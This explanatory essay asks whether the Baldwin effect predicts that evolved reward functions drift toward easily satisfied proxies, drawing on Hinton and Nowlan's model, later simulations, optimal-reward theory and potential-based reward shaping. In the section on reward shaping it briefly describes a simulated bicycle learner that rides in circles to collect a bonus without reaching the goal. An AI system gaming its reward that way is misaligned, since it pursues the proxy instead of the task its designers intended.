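# Does the Baldwin effect predict that learning will pull evolved reward functions toward easily satisfied proxies?

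## What are the Baldwin effect and an evolved reward function?

The Baldwin effect is the influence of individual learning on a species' genetic evolution. Animals that learn a useful habit survive where others die, and over many generations natural selection can build the habit, or part of it, into their descendants' genes. Learning affects which animals live long enough to breed and which inherited differences between them matter, even though an animal's eggs and sperm never carry what it learned.

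Most writing on the Baldwin effect is about behaviour that ancestors had to learn and their descendants are born able to do. But animals also inherit the likes and dislikes from which they learn. Babies, for example, like sugar without being taught to. If learning can steer the evolution of behaviour, it might also steer the evolution of likes, perhaps towards ones that are easy to satisfy. This idea needs care because "easy to satisfy" can mean two different things.

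### From organic selection to the Baldwin effect

The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, the English comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn each arrived at the idea independently in 1896. In *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*, the historian of science Gregory Radick recounts how Morgan presented his version to the New York Academy of Sciences that winter, then heard Baldwin present the same proposal at the same meeting. Osborn proposed the idea within a few months.

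The Baldwin effect was proposed during a dispute about heredity. Followers of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that parents pass on to their offspring changes they acquire through use and habit. The German zoologist August Weismann had argued that this is impossible because the cells of the body contribute nothing to the reproductive cells. But many instincts look like habits that have become hereditary, and Weismann's side had to explain them without assuming that habits can be inherited.

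Baldwin (1896) illustrated the effect with an imaginary case in *A New Factor in Evolution*. Suppose some creatures hold objects with the thumb and fingers all on one side. Under pressure, a few discover how to set the thumb against the fingers, and the new grip is so useful that the young who fail to learn it die. The survivors' young are clever or imitative enough to learn it too. Each generation learns the grip afresh, which keeps the species alive while inborn variations that favour the grip accumulate, until thumb-grasping becomes instinctive.

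Morgan gave the fuller account of how inherited variation responds, in *On Modification and Variation*. He compared each inherited trait to a pendulum. In a species that already fits its surroundings, selection damps every pendulum that swings far. When the surroundings change, some animals cope by adjusting during life, for example by strengthening a bone through use. An inborn tendency towards a stronger bone then helps, because the adjustment starts from a higher level and can go further, while an inborn tendency towards a weaker bone hinders it. The pendulum for that trait is now free to swing, but only towards a stronger bone. "Modification would lead; variation follow in its wake," Morgan wrote. The following year, Baldwin (1897) called acquired changes the "fostering nurses" of inborn ones in *Organic Selection*, a brief statement he prepared in consultation with the other two men.

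Baldwin called the process "organic selection." The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson renamed it "the Baldwin effect" in 1953 and broke it into steps, which Radick quotes. First, individuals acquire useful changes that are not hereditary. Then genetic factors that produce similar characteristics appear in the population. Finally, selection spreads those factors, and what individuals once had to acquire becomes hereditary. Simpson thought the process was possible and perhaps real but mattered little to evolutionary theory, and the philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, thinks he was probably right. Much earlier, the psychologist James McKeen Cattell had objected in his review of Baldwin's paper that if the capacity to adapt is itself an inborn variation, then chance variation and natural selection still explain the whole process, and there is no new factor. This is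 a fair objection to the idea's novelty, but it doesn't refute the mechanism.

The Baldwin effect produces results that resemble Lamarck's, but through a different mechanism. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, the computer scientist Peter Turney gives the example of a short-necked animal that stretches to reach leaves. In Lamarck's account, its young would inherit slightly longer necks, which would require some way of changing the genes to match the stretched neck. In Baldwin's account, the young inherit only the ability to stretch. Selection favours good stretchers, who keep the population alive, and meanwhile any animal that happens to be born with a longer neck does slightly better still.

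The related term "genetic assimilation" is more confusing. The biologist Conrad Waddington coined it for a trait he bred into fruit flies, which at first appeared only after a shock to the embryo and later appeared without one. This process doesn't require learning, and the trait need not even be useful in the wild. Later authors extended the term to learned habits, so it now often means the process by which any acquired trait becomes innate. *Sinking In*, by the psychologists Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, points out that some biologists resist this broader use and keep the term for cases where a changed environment exposes existing genetic variation to selection. Even in the broader sense, a Baldwin effect can occur without genetic assimilation, because learning can change which genes spread, for instance by favouring better learners, without any learned habit becoming innate.

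### Why learning comes first and then recedes

Heyes and colleagues describe a population of squirrels that invaders have driven into a forest where the only food is an unfamiliar nut. The nut is nutritious, but opening it takes a complicated sequence of biting and hammering. A few squirrels discover the sequence through luck and desperation.

At first, selection favours squirrels that can learn the sequence. A squirrel whose inherited wiring is nearly right would eat no better than one whose wiring is badly wrong if it couldn't learn, but with practice it eats almost as well as one born knowing what to do.

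Once most squirrels can open the nuts, the drawbacks of learning begin to matter. A young squirrel goes hungry while it practises, burns energy on failed attempts, and through bad luck may never have the experiences it needs. Turney complains that researchers who simulate evolution on computers had emphasised the benefits of learning and neglected these drawbacks, which are half of the effect. He notes that, other things equal, selection favours shorter learning periods. So a mutation that makes one step of the sequence inborn gives a squirrel a head start, and such mutations spread. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan's 1987 computer model made this shift from learned to inborn components famous.

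In *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, the philosopher David Papineau expects genes to take over a learned behaviour where the environment is stable for a long time, and learning to persist where it varies. He grants that inborn behaviour is more reliable and takes fewer resources to acquire, but an animal born with a fixed habit is stuck with it when its environment changes. Genes may also take over only part of a behaviour. Papineau cites the woodpecker finches of the Galápagos, which probe for grubs with twigs. Their tool use is largely innate, yet young birds still need a little trial and error. Over longer spans, learning may even replace instinct. According to Radick, the anatomist Edwin Ray Lankester argued around 1900 that instincts have tended to give way to what he called "educability" as brains grew larger.

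It is hard to say how often the Baldwin effect has occurred in nature. Heyes and colleagues, who believe in the effect, concede that it has "few well-validated empirical examples", because the ancestral and intermediate forms of most behaviours have left no trace.

### Reward, fitness and what stands between them

In the squirrel story, the kernel's good taste signals success, and the squirrel repeats whatever it did just before. Reinforcement learning is the study of this kind of learning in animals and machines. An agent acts in some situation and receives a number called the reward. Its learning algorithm then adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward it can expect over time. The reward function is the rule that turns the agent's situation into that number. Nobody can read this number in an animal, where it represents how a pleasant taste or a pain strengthens or weakens the behaviour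 that led to it.

Reward differs from fitness, which in nature means reproductive success. When a child eats a ripe berry, finds it sweet, and reaches for another, the sweetness is the reward. Over evolutionary time, sweet foods tended to carry calories, and ancestors who liked them ate better and left more descendants. Sweetness is therefore a proxy, meaning something that is rewarded in place of fitness because it has tended to go with fitness. Turney explains that evolution has to work through proxies because an organism has no practical way to tell whether a given action will contribute to its genetic success. It therefore can't have maximising that success as its goal. Instead it pursues simpler goals such as "seek sweet, fatty food", and how well these serve it depends on the environment. A berry and a saccharin tablet are both sweet, but only the berry provides calories. A proxy's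 validity in a particular environment is the amount of fitness an agent gains by obtaining the proxy there.

This example involves two processes that run at very different speeds. The inner loop is the child's learning, which happens within one lifetime. The outer loop is natural selection, which works across generations and sets the inner loop's starting point and goal. Turney describes software with the same structure. Each program in an evolving population learned to sort cases into classes as accurately as it could, while the outer loop kept the programs that sorted at the lowest cost. Accuracy was the reward in the inner loop and low cost was the fitness in the outer loop, so a program could do well on one and poorly on the other.

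### What evolution can set in a learner

One of Morgan's experiments, which Radick retells, helps to separate three things a learner inherits: its starting behaviour, its learning rule and its reward function. A newly hatched chick, offered a mixture of two kinds of caterpillar, pecks at both. One kind tastes nasty, and when the chick is offered the mixture again, it takes only the other kind. The indiscriminate pecking is its starting behaviour. Its learning rule is its brain's capacity to link the look of a caterpillar with the taste. Morgan insisted that the chick inherits this capacity as much as it inherits the pecking, but Osborn thought the power to adapt during life was a basic property of living matter, which selection had not produced. The chick's reward function is the tongue and brain that register one taste as bad and the other as good. If these tastes were reversed, the same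 chick, with the same pecking and learning rule, would learn to eat the kind it now avoids.

Chastain (2018), in *Information Theory, Developmental Psychology, and the Baldwin Effect*, puts the relation into a formula:

$$P_T = \Phi(P_0, R_T)$$

Here $P_0$ is the animal's initial phenotype, which is its instincts alone. $R_T$ is the history of rewards it receives over a life of length $T$, and $\Phi$ is the process that turns the two into its final phenotype, $P_T$. For the chick, $P_0$ is the instinct to peck and $\Phi$ is the process of forming associations. The reward function, which has no symbol here, generates $R_T$ from what happens to the animal.

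The classic Baldwin effect concerns $P_0$. Animals learn to improve on a poor starting behaviour, and selection then moves that starting behaviour closer to what they would have learned. This requires learning to produce useful behaviour. Chastain reads Baldwin as assuming that it does, and that the rewards a young animal gets from trying out movements are a good approximation to the fitness of those movements. Under that assumption, one can replace the history of rewards in the formula with a history of fitnesses, $F_T$, and lose little. *A New Factor in Evolution* supports this reading. It ties pleasure to what is "vitally beneficial" and pain to what is harmful, and holds that pleasure and pain determine which movements the animal keeps.

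That assumption may not hold when the reward function evolves. Genes partly determine which tastes please an animal, so selection can change its preferences, and nothing guarantees that $R_T$ will stay close to $F_T$ as they change.

### Two readings of "easily satisfied"

Learning takes time and energy, so selection favours animals that need less of it. An animal can need less learning if it is born with more of the behaviour already in place, which is the classic Baldwin effect, or if it is born with a reward that is easier to get. The Baldwin effect applies to reward functions through this second route, and what it predicts depends on what "easier" means.

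In the squirrel example, a mutation could make gnawing on anything hard and round feel good. An ordinary squirrel gets no reward until it has completed the whole sequence and tasted the kernel, which may take weeks of practice. The mutant gets its reward within minutes of finding a nut. On one reading, an easily satisfied reward is one with a short learning time, which is the time a given learner needs before it reliably gets the reward. The question is then whether selection favours such rewards by penalising slow learning.

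On the other reading, an easily satisfied reward is one that an animal can get without improving its fitness. For example, a mutant rewarded for gnawing hard, round objects could gnaw pebbles instead of nuts and get plenty of reward but no food. The question is then whether selection favours such rewards.

The answers may differ because learning faster spares the squirrel hunger and wasted effort, which selection can favour directly, while reward without food gives it no reproductive advantage, however enjoyable. Yet the same mutation can make reward easy in both senses. If gnawing itself is rewarding, the squirrel gets the reward before the nut is open, but it also gets the reward when there is no nut. The mutant may learn to open nuts sooner than its neighbours in a forest with few pebbles, but it may starve where pebbles are everywhere.

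## When does learning speed up genetic change, and which learned traits become innate?

An animal that would otherwise spend half its life practising benefits much more from a shorter learning period than one that learns in an afternoon. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) presents a computer model simple enough to quantify this difference. Most later simulations of the Baldwin effect extend or challenge that model.

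### Hinton and Nowlan's model

Each organism in the model has a small neural network with 20 possible connections. Each connection can be present or absent, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible wirings. Only one is useful, and a network with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right. Hinton and Nowlan compare the useful wiring to a needle in a haystack.

The organism has 20 genes, one for each connection. A gene set to 1 makes its connection correct, a gene set to 0 makes it wrong, and a gene set to "?" leaves it to be set by learning. The organism learns by setting all its open connections at random on each try, and it stops if it finds the correct wiring. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed.

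Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the remaining details. There are 1,000 organisms, and each gets up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, each gene has a one-half chance of being "?" and a one-quarter chance each of being 0 or 1. An organism that succeeds after $i$ guesses has a fitness of

$$F = 1 + \frac{19(1000 - i)}{1000}$$

An organism born with twenty 1s needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20. One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms become parents more often, and each offspring takes the first part of its string of genes from one parent and the rest from another. The offspring inherits any question marks unchanged, so it inherits nothing that its parents learned.

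Only about three of the 1,000 founders will have no 0s. Such a founder typically has thirteen question marks, and so 8,192 combinations to guess among, and will probably run out of guesses before it finds the right wiring. Because it might succeed, its expected fitness is about 2.1, while nearly every other founder's is exactly 1. Its descendants spread, and any descendant with a 1 in place of a question mark tends to find the wiring sooner and leave even more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

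If an organism has $q$ open genes and the rest are correct, each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-q}$. Averaging the fitness formula over the possible numbers of guesses gives these values:

| Open genes | Expected fitness | Rise in fitness from making one more gene innate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.1 | 49% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 19.96 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 20 | – |

An organism with ten open genes can expect to leave nearly 50% more offspring if one of those genes is instead set correctly from birth. An organism with only one open gene needs two guesses on average and has a thousand, so having that gene set correctly from birth hardly increases its expected offspring.

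After 50 generations the 0s had almost gone, and the question marks seemed to have settled at about 45% of all genes. At that level, an average organism has nine open genes and an expected fitness of about 11.6. Hinton and Nowlan pointed to the weak selection on the last few genes, but this can't be the whole explanation. When an organism has nine open genes, making one more innate still raises fitness by about 31%. Turney reports that when Inman Harvey ran the model for 500 generations, the question marks kept falling but never disappeared. Turney attributes the remainder to drift, because random mutation keeps producing new question marks and selection barely acts against them when an organism has only a few.

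Hinton and Nowlan also assume, as they discuss in a footnote, that the organism can recognise the right wiring when it finds it. Otherwise it wouldn't know when to stop guessing. They point out that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, and suggest that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors learned to reach. In their model the goal never changes and reaching it always increases fitness, whereas in David Ackley and Michael Littman's 1991 simulation the goals could evolve. Hinton and Nowlan's results therefore apply to rewards that are slow or quick to obtain, but not to rewards that an organism can obtain without benefit.

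### How learning hides genetic differences

The weak selection at the bottom of the table is an example of the hiding effect, in which learning makes different genotypes perform almost equally well and so weakens selection between them. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, analyse a clearer case, a model by the biologist Daniel Papaj of insects that must adapt to a new host plant. Each insect is born with some tendency $x$ to respond correctly to the plant, where 0 is the worst value and 1 is ideal. With experience it closes the gap, quickly at first and then more slowly, so that after $t$ learning trials its response is

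$$z = 1 - (1 - x)e^{-Lt}$$

where $L$ is its learning rate. Its fitness is $1 - (1 - \bar{z})^2$, where $\bar{z}$ is its average response over its life.

If two insects are born with tendencies of 0.2 and 0.8 and can't learn, their fitnesses are 0.36 and 0.96, so the second leaves about 2.7 times as many offspring. If both can learn, with a learning rate of 0.06 and 100 trials, their fitnesses rise to 0.98 and 0.999, a difference of less than 2%. The second insect still does better because it makes fewer mistakes when young, but selection now favours its genes only slightly.

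The idea is older than these models. Lambert's *Baldwin Effect* quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who wrote in 1970 that when individuals can adjust to current conditions "there is no selective advantage in changing the genotype". That is a little too strong for Papaj's insects, where genetic change still brings a small advantage, but a small advantage may have very little effect over a limited number of generations.

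### The dispute over whether learning speeds up evolution

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved their problem. They argued that even if an organism with twenty 1s arose by chance, mating with an ordinary partner would break up the combination, so it would leave fewer than one perfect offspring on average. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith agreed, and other researchers repeated the point for years.

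Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) did the calculation in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* and got a different answer. Suppose a perfect organism supplies the first part of the offspring's genes and a random partner supplies the rest. If the partner supplies only the last gene, the offspring is perfect half the time. If the partner supplies the last two, it is perfect a quarter of the time, and so on. Averaged over all 19 places where the string of genes can be cut, the chance is about one in 19. But a perfect organism has 20 times the normal fitness, so it gets about 20 such matings and produces slightly more than one perfect offspring on average. If we also count the matings in which it supplies the second part, the number approaches two in a large population. Perfect organisms should therefore multiply exponentially once one appears.

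Their simulations support this. With 1,000 organisms and no learning, the perfect genotype took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. With about 10,000 organisms it took over almost every time, and with 100,000 it took 28 generations on average, similar to Hinton and Nowlan's result with learning. They also corrected an equation for asexual organisms from an earlier paper that Fontanari had co-written, which wrongly treated genes as reshuffling every generation. For an infinitely large population, the old equation gives about 520 million generations to settle on the right wiring, and the corrected one gives 15.

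Santos and colleagues refuted the claim that learning was necessary, which is narrower than their title's claim that the speed-up is an "illusion". In their figures, evolution without learning still failed in most runs at Hinton and Nowlan's population size. For learning to help, they say, the number of guesses must roughly match the number of combinations a typical organism has to search, and the population must be smaller than about a tenth of the number of possible genotypes. Hinton and Nowlan's settings satisfy both conditions. With 30 connections and still only 1,000 guesses, even an enormous population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

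A thousand learners making up to a thousand guesses each can test up to a million wirings per generation. Santos and colleagues find that this achieves about as much as 100,000 organisms that don't learn, so one additional organism is worth about ten guesses. Hinton and Nowlan had claimed that a guess could be almost as useful as a whole new organism, which now looks like an overestimate. But they were surely right that a guess takes much less energy than producing an organism. A squirrel uses far less energy biting a nut in ten different ways than raising another squirrel.

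Another objection concerns the haystack itself. Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, gave the claimed speed-up that name and observed that the models showing it give high fitness to one ideal phenotype and treat all others as equally bad. Hinton and Nowlan had conceded that their example was extreme and unrealistic, and that the effect would be of little interest to biologists who think evolution usually has smooth slopes to climb. It is hard to know how often real animals face anything like the haystack, and Santos and colleagues say they haven't shown that the Baldwin effect is unlikely in nature.

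Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers measure how soon a useful phenotype appears or how soon it becomes genetically fixed. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, summarise Ancel's work from 1999 and 2000 as showing that plasticity makes the phenotype appear sooner but delays its genetic fixation. An animal that can learn a habit has less need of genes for it.

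### A rule for which way learning pushes

Paenke and colleagues found a general condition that covers both outcomes. They define a gain function, which is the fitness of a genotype $x$ with learning divided by its fitness without learning:

$$g(x) = \frac{f_{\text{learning}}(x)}{f_{\text{no learning}}(x)}$$

If this ratio rises towards the better genotypes, learning speeds up genetic change. If it falls, learning slows it down, and if it is flat, learning makes no difference. We use a ratio because organisms reproduce in proportion to their fitness, so doubling everyone's fitness changes nothing, while adding the same amount to everyone's fitness shrinks the better ones' advantage. For example, if two organisms have fitnesses of 1 and 2 and learning adds 1 to each, the better one's advantage falls from 100% to 50%.

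In Papaj's model, learning multiplies the fitness of the poorly born insect by about 2.7 and that of the well-born insect by only 1.04. This shrinks the well-born insect's relative advantage, so learning slows evolution. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, an organism whose open connections start out wrong would have a fitness of 1 without learning. Learning raises this to 7.9 if it has ten open genes and to 19.4 if it has five. This gives organisms with fewer open genes an advantage, so learning speeds evolution up. But learning slows the final step. Correcting the last wrong gene multiplies fitness by 20 without learning, but raises it by only 0.2% with learning. Both sides of the dispute can find support in Hinton and Nowlan's model because it shows the speed-up and the hiding effect at different stages.

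Paenke and colleagues also simulated two kinds of learning on an S-shaped fitness curve. When learning improved every animal's trait by the same amount, evolution slowed everywhere, even on the lower part of the curve, where each further improvement brings a larger gain in fitness than the one before. When animals born with better traits learned more, evolution sped up at first and later slowed. The effect also depends on the shape of the curve. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model in which plasticity sped up evolution on a single peak with sharper sides than a bell curve and slowed it on an ordinary bell curve.

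The rule is exact only in the short term and while a population is climbing a single slope. It can't predict how long a population will take to cross a valley of low fitness to a higher peak. For that, Paenke and colleagues point to a model by Borenstein and others, in which the crossing time depends on the valley's depth. Learning makes the valley shallower, so on average the population crosses it sooner.

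### Which learned traits become innate

Besides affecting the speed of evolution, learning may leave strong selection on some components of a complex behaviour and almost none on others. Morgan and colleagues investigated which components selection makes innate.

They simulated 1,000 asexual organisms with ten traits each. Every trait has one gene, which comes in two versions. The innate version guarantees that the organism will have the trait, and the plastic version gives it a probability $p$ of acquiring the trait by learning. If the trait adds an amount $f$ to fitness, the plastic version is worth $pf$ on average and the innate version is worth $f$. The advantage of being born with the trait is therefore

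$$f - pf = (1 - p)f$$

If a trait is worth 0.1 and half of learners acquire it, this advantage is 0.05. If 95% of learners acquire it, the advantage is only 0.005.

When a gene mutates, it becomes plastic nine times out of ten, so a trait stays innate only where selection is strong enough to counteract mutation. After 500 generations, the innate version was most common for traits that were important to fitness and for traits that were hard to learn, as the formula would suggest. Easily learned traits mostly stayed learned. Morgan and colleagues skewed the mutations to make such differences easier to see, but they found the same pattern without the skew, and also when the organisms reproduced sexually.

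Traits can also depend on one another. The Yandruwandha, an Aboriginal people of Australia, eat nardoo seeds, which are poisonous unless soaked, so the other preparation steps are useless without soaking. In the simulations, the more the traits depended on each other, the more of them became innate. When each trait was useful only if the organism had the earlier ones, the early traits became innate more often than the later ones, because an organism that lacked the first trait got no benefit from the rest.

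Learning from others weakens selection for innate traits. In a model by Morgan and colleagues, the chance of learning a trait rose as more of the previous generation had it. How common the innate version became in the long run depended mostly on how easy the trait was to learn when everyone else had it. The innate version ended up at about 10%, the level that mutation alone would produce, if learning was then certain, and at about 90% if learning was impossible even then. In some versions of the model, learning became easy only once the trait was common, so innate genes first spread and made it common, then declined because the young could learn it from others. Morgan and colleagues suggest that human language might have passed through a stage like this.

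They then replaced the simulated learners with people. Each of 18 parallel simulations had 40 generations of 60 participants, so 2,400 people took part. Participants had 15 seconds to study eight cartoon amoebas correctly sorted into "good" and "bad", then sorted them from memory. Each participant also had eight simulated genes, one per amoeba. These genes did not affect what the participant saw, but if a gene was innate, its amoeba counted as correct whatever the participant answered. Participants with higher scores were more likely to pass their simulated genes on to the next 60 people.

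The amoebas followed one of three kinds of rule. The simplest used a single feature, such as colour. A harder rule combined two features, and the hardest used one feature but had exceptions. Mutation alone would have made about 25% of the genes innate.

| Rule | Correct answers without help from genes | Innate genes in the last generation |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 99% | 28% |
| Two features combined | 89% | 42% |
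| One feature with exceptions | 85% | 60% |

The pattern also held within the hardest rule. Participants correctly sorted 73% of the exceptions and 88% of the other amoebas, while the innate version reached 76% for the exceptions and 55% for the rest. Selection had almost no effect where people almost never made a mistake.

This is good evidence that selection can pick out the hard parts of a task even when the learners are real people. It is weaker evidence about genes, because the innate version worked perfectly and had no drawbacks, which may not be true of a real instinct. "Hard to learn" here means that learning often fails. Morgan and colleagues didn't penalize learners for taking time, so a skill that takes years but that everyone eventually masters would count as easy. Hinton and Nowlan did penalize time, and they similarly found that the genes that stayed open to learning longest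 were the few that an organism could settle in a handful of guesses.

Morgan and colleagues expect the Baldwin effect to produce quick, dependable learning, and they think real animals show it. For example, a young archer fish gets much better at shooting down insects with jets of water after watching an adult do it once. But it would also learn this quickly if the skill had always been easy to learn, without any Baldwin effect.

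This means that a reward in an evolving reward function is unlikely to become unnecessary for learning just because it is quick to obtain. If young animals soon learn the behaviour that leads to a sweet taste, there is little selection for making that behaviour innate, and they continue to need the taste to learn it. The behaviours most likely to become instincts are important ones that animals learn slowly or unreliably from the reward.

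### When learning changes where evolution ends up

In the cases above, learning changes how fast a population reaches a genotype, or how far it gets. Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, found that learning can also lead a population to a different genotype. They call this the "Baldwin veering effect".

Their simulated animals forage for two kinds of food whose supply changes with the seasons. Each animal inherits an aptitude between 0 and 1. Animals at either end specialize in one food, and those in the middle can gather both, but neither very well. Animals that couldn't learn evolved into two groups of specialists, each about half the population, while those that could learn evolved towards the middle.

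Bennati and colleagues explain the result with a formula for fitness. If the two foods are equally common, an animal with aptitude $a$ has a fitness of

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1,\, a + \delta)^k + \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1,\, 1 - a + \delta)^k - c\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is how far learning can move an animal's skill from its inborn aptitude, $c$ is the fitness lost by being able to learn, and $k$ sets the advantage of specialising. In this example $k$ is 2, and $c$ is left out because it is the same for every animal. Without learning, a pure specialist has a fitness of 0.5, and a generalist midway between the two foods has 0.25. If learning can move skill by half the range, the generalist can become perfect at gathering either food, so its fitness rises to 1. The specialist is already perfect at one food but can only become mediocre at the other, so its fitness rises only to 0.625.

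If learning can move skill further, say by 0.7, every aptitude between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the same top fitness. Selection then favours none of these aptitudes over the others, which is the hiding effect again. At the other extreme, animals that learn too slowly for the length of the seasons are better off specialising. Bennati and colleagues conclude that the veering effect depends on how fast animals learn compared with how fast the environment changes. The formula simplifies slow learning by treating it as a smaller range, but the foraging simulation, in which learning took time, gave the same result.

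The generalist's genes would be the worse ones if nobody could learn. Selection favours them because they are a good starting point for learning. Something similar must hold for an inherited reward function, which affects an animal's behaviour only through what the animal learns. Whether selection favours a reward function therefore depends only on how well it works with that animal's way of learning, in the time the animal has.

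### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from strings of 20 genes to more complicated systems. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) replaces learning with cooperation. A trait that is useless alone can be valuable in a group whose other members have complementary traits, so selection can favour part of a solution before any individual has all of it.

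A simulation can combine evolution with learning without demonstrating the Baldwin effect. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) let thousands of simulated cells, each with its own neural network, compete for space and energy over 50,000 generations. Some populations changed by evolution alone, and others also used reinforcement learning. The populations with reinforcement learning reached higher fitness in training, but when Ge and Cheng stopped all learning and evolution and set the trained cells against each other, the winners varied from run to run. They treat the Baldwin effect as a hypothesis that would have to be tested in separate experiments that remove learning or evolution.

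Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, looked at variety instead of speed. He evolved small networks that adjust the moves suggested by a chess program, and in half of the runs the networks could also learn during each game. At generation 11, the runs with learning varied less from one another than the runs without it. By generation 34 they varied more, and at generation 50 the variance between them was 2.4 times as high as between the runs without learning. Hiding could explain the early similarity, and the later variety would mean that learning had begun to amplify genetic differences. But there were only ten runs of each kind, and the final difference was not significant in one of the two statistical tests. Resendez Prado doesn't claim to have fully demonstrated the Baldwin effect, which he says would require tracking genetic assimilation over hundreds of generations.

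The most important result for evolved rewards comes from Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They briefly trained every network in a population by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connection strengths to reduce its errors. They then chose the parents by their performance after training, but gave the offspring slightly altered copies of the connection strengths the parents had before training. Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues had already evolved starting points for gradient descent in 2018. In an assessment published with the new paper in *eLife*, the editors call its evidence incomplete and question how far its models differ from earlier ones.

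One of the tasks was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations the networks got no better at this before training, although in the classic version of the Baldwin effect some of the knowledge should have become innate. They did get much faster at learning it. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes through the training data to master the task, and one from the last generation needed 148.

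The task and the measure of success used to train the networks stayed the same throughout. Evolution cut the learning time to less than a tenth by changing only where learning started. So when an animal learns very quickly to obtain a reward, we can't conclude that selection has replaced a hard reward with an easier one. Its ancestors may have pursued the same reward but taken much longer to learn how to get it.

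## In theory, which reward functions does selection favour when the learner is limited?

Selection will replace a slow reward with a quicker one only if animals with the quicker one leave more offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, generalise this comparison to define an optimal reward function. It is the one that gives a particular learner, with its own senses, memory and learning rule, the highest average fitness across the environments it might be born into. A fitness function scores the learner's whole history, meaning everything it observes and does during its life in one of these environments, for example by counting offspring.

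Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the definition as

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is the learner, $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have, and $E$ is an environment from the range $P$. The history $h$ results when the learner pursues the reward $r$ in $E$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

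The formula has no term for how much reward the learner collected, so selection can favour a reward function only for the behaviour it leads to.

The best reward function also depends on the learner, so one that is best for one species may be poor for another in the same forest. One option is to reward fitness itself, for example with one unit of reward at each birth and nothing otherwise. Singh and colleagues include this fitness-based reward among the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than it and may do better. An animal rewarded only for births would get a handful of rewards in its lifetime, and would have to work out from them which of its thousands of meals and journeys had helped. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, credit the economist Arthur Robson with identifying this small-sample problem in 2001.

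### Changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour alone

Different reward functions can call for the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how courses of action rank. Neither does adding the same amount to the reward at every moment, provided the animal's behaviour doesn't affect how long it lives.

A reward that arrives whatever the animal does is such an addition. A squirrel born with a permanent feeling of pleasure would be extremely easy to satisfy, but the feeling would give an ideal learner no reason to choose one action over another, so selection would neither favour nor oppose it. A taste for gnawing pebbles would be harmful, because it would take up time the squirrel could spend eating.

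Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious change to a reward function that also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Engineers often use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards on the way to a goal so that the learner gets there sooner. But the learner may pursue the extra rewards and never reach the goal. In one case, a learner that got extra reward for steering a simulated bicycle towards a target learned to ride in circles, because it earned the bonus on each approach and was not penalised for turning away.

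Ng and colleagues avoid this by assigning each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the learner moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, its reward becomes

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 by which the learner marks down a reward for each step of delay. Take a squirrel with $\gamma = 1$, and let the potential be 0 before it starts on a nut, 1 when it has cracked the shell and 2 when it has exposed the kernel. Cracking the shell earns one extra unit and exposing the kernel earns another. But if the squirrel drops the cracked nut and starts on a new one, it goes back to a potential of 0 and loses the unit it gained. Cracking nut after nut without eating therefore brings it nothing. Eating also takes it back to 0, but then it has tasted the kernel.

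The same cancellation happens over a whole life. If we add up the extra rewards over $T$ steps, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the discount factor is below 1 and the learner lives a long time, the first term on the right is almost zero. The second term depends only on where the learner started, so the learner's later choices can't affect it. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of addition may change the best behaviour.

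If shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, it can only help the animal learn that behaviour faster, and the animal can get the same help without any change to its rewards. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward will follow each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes exactly the same adjustments whether it receives the shaping reward or starts with estimates already raised by the potential. A squirrel born expecting good things to follow from a cracked shell learns just like one that gets the extra rewards. What looks like an evolved reward may therefore be an evolved starting point for learning, which is where the classic Baldwin effect operates.

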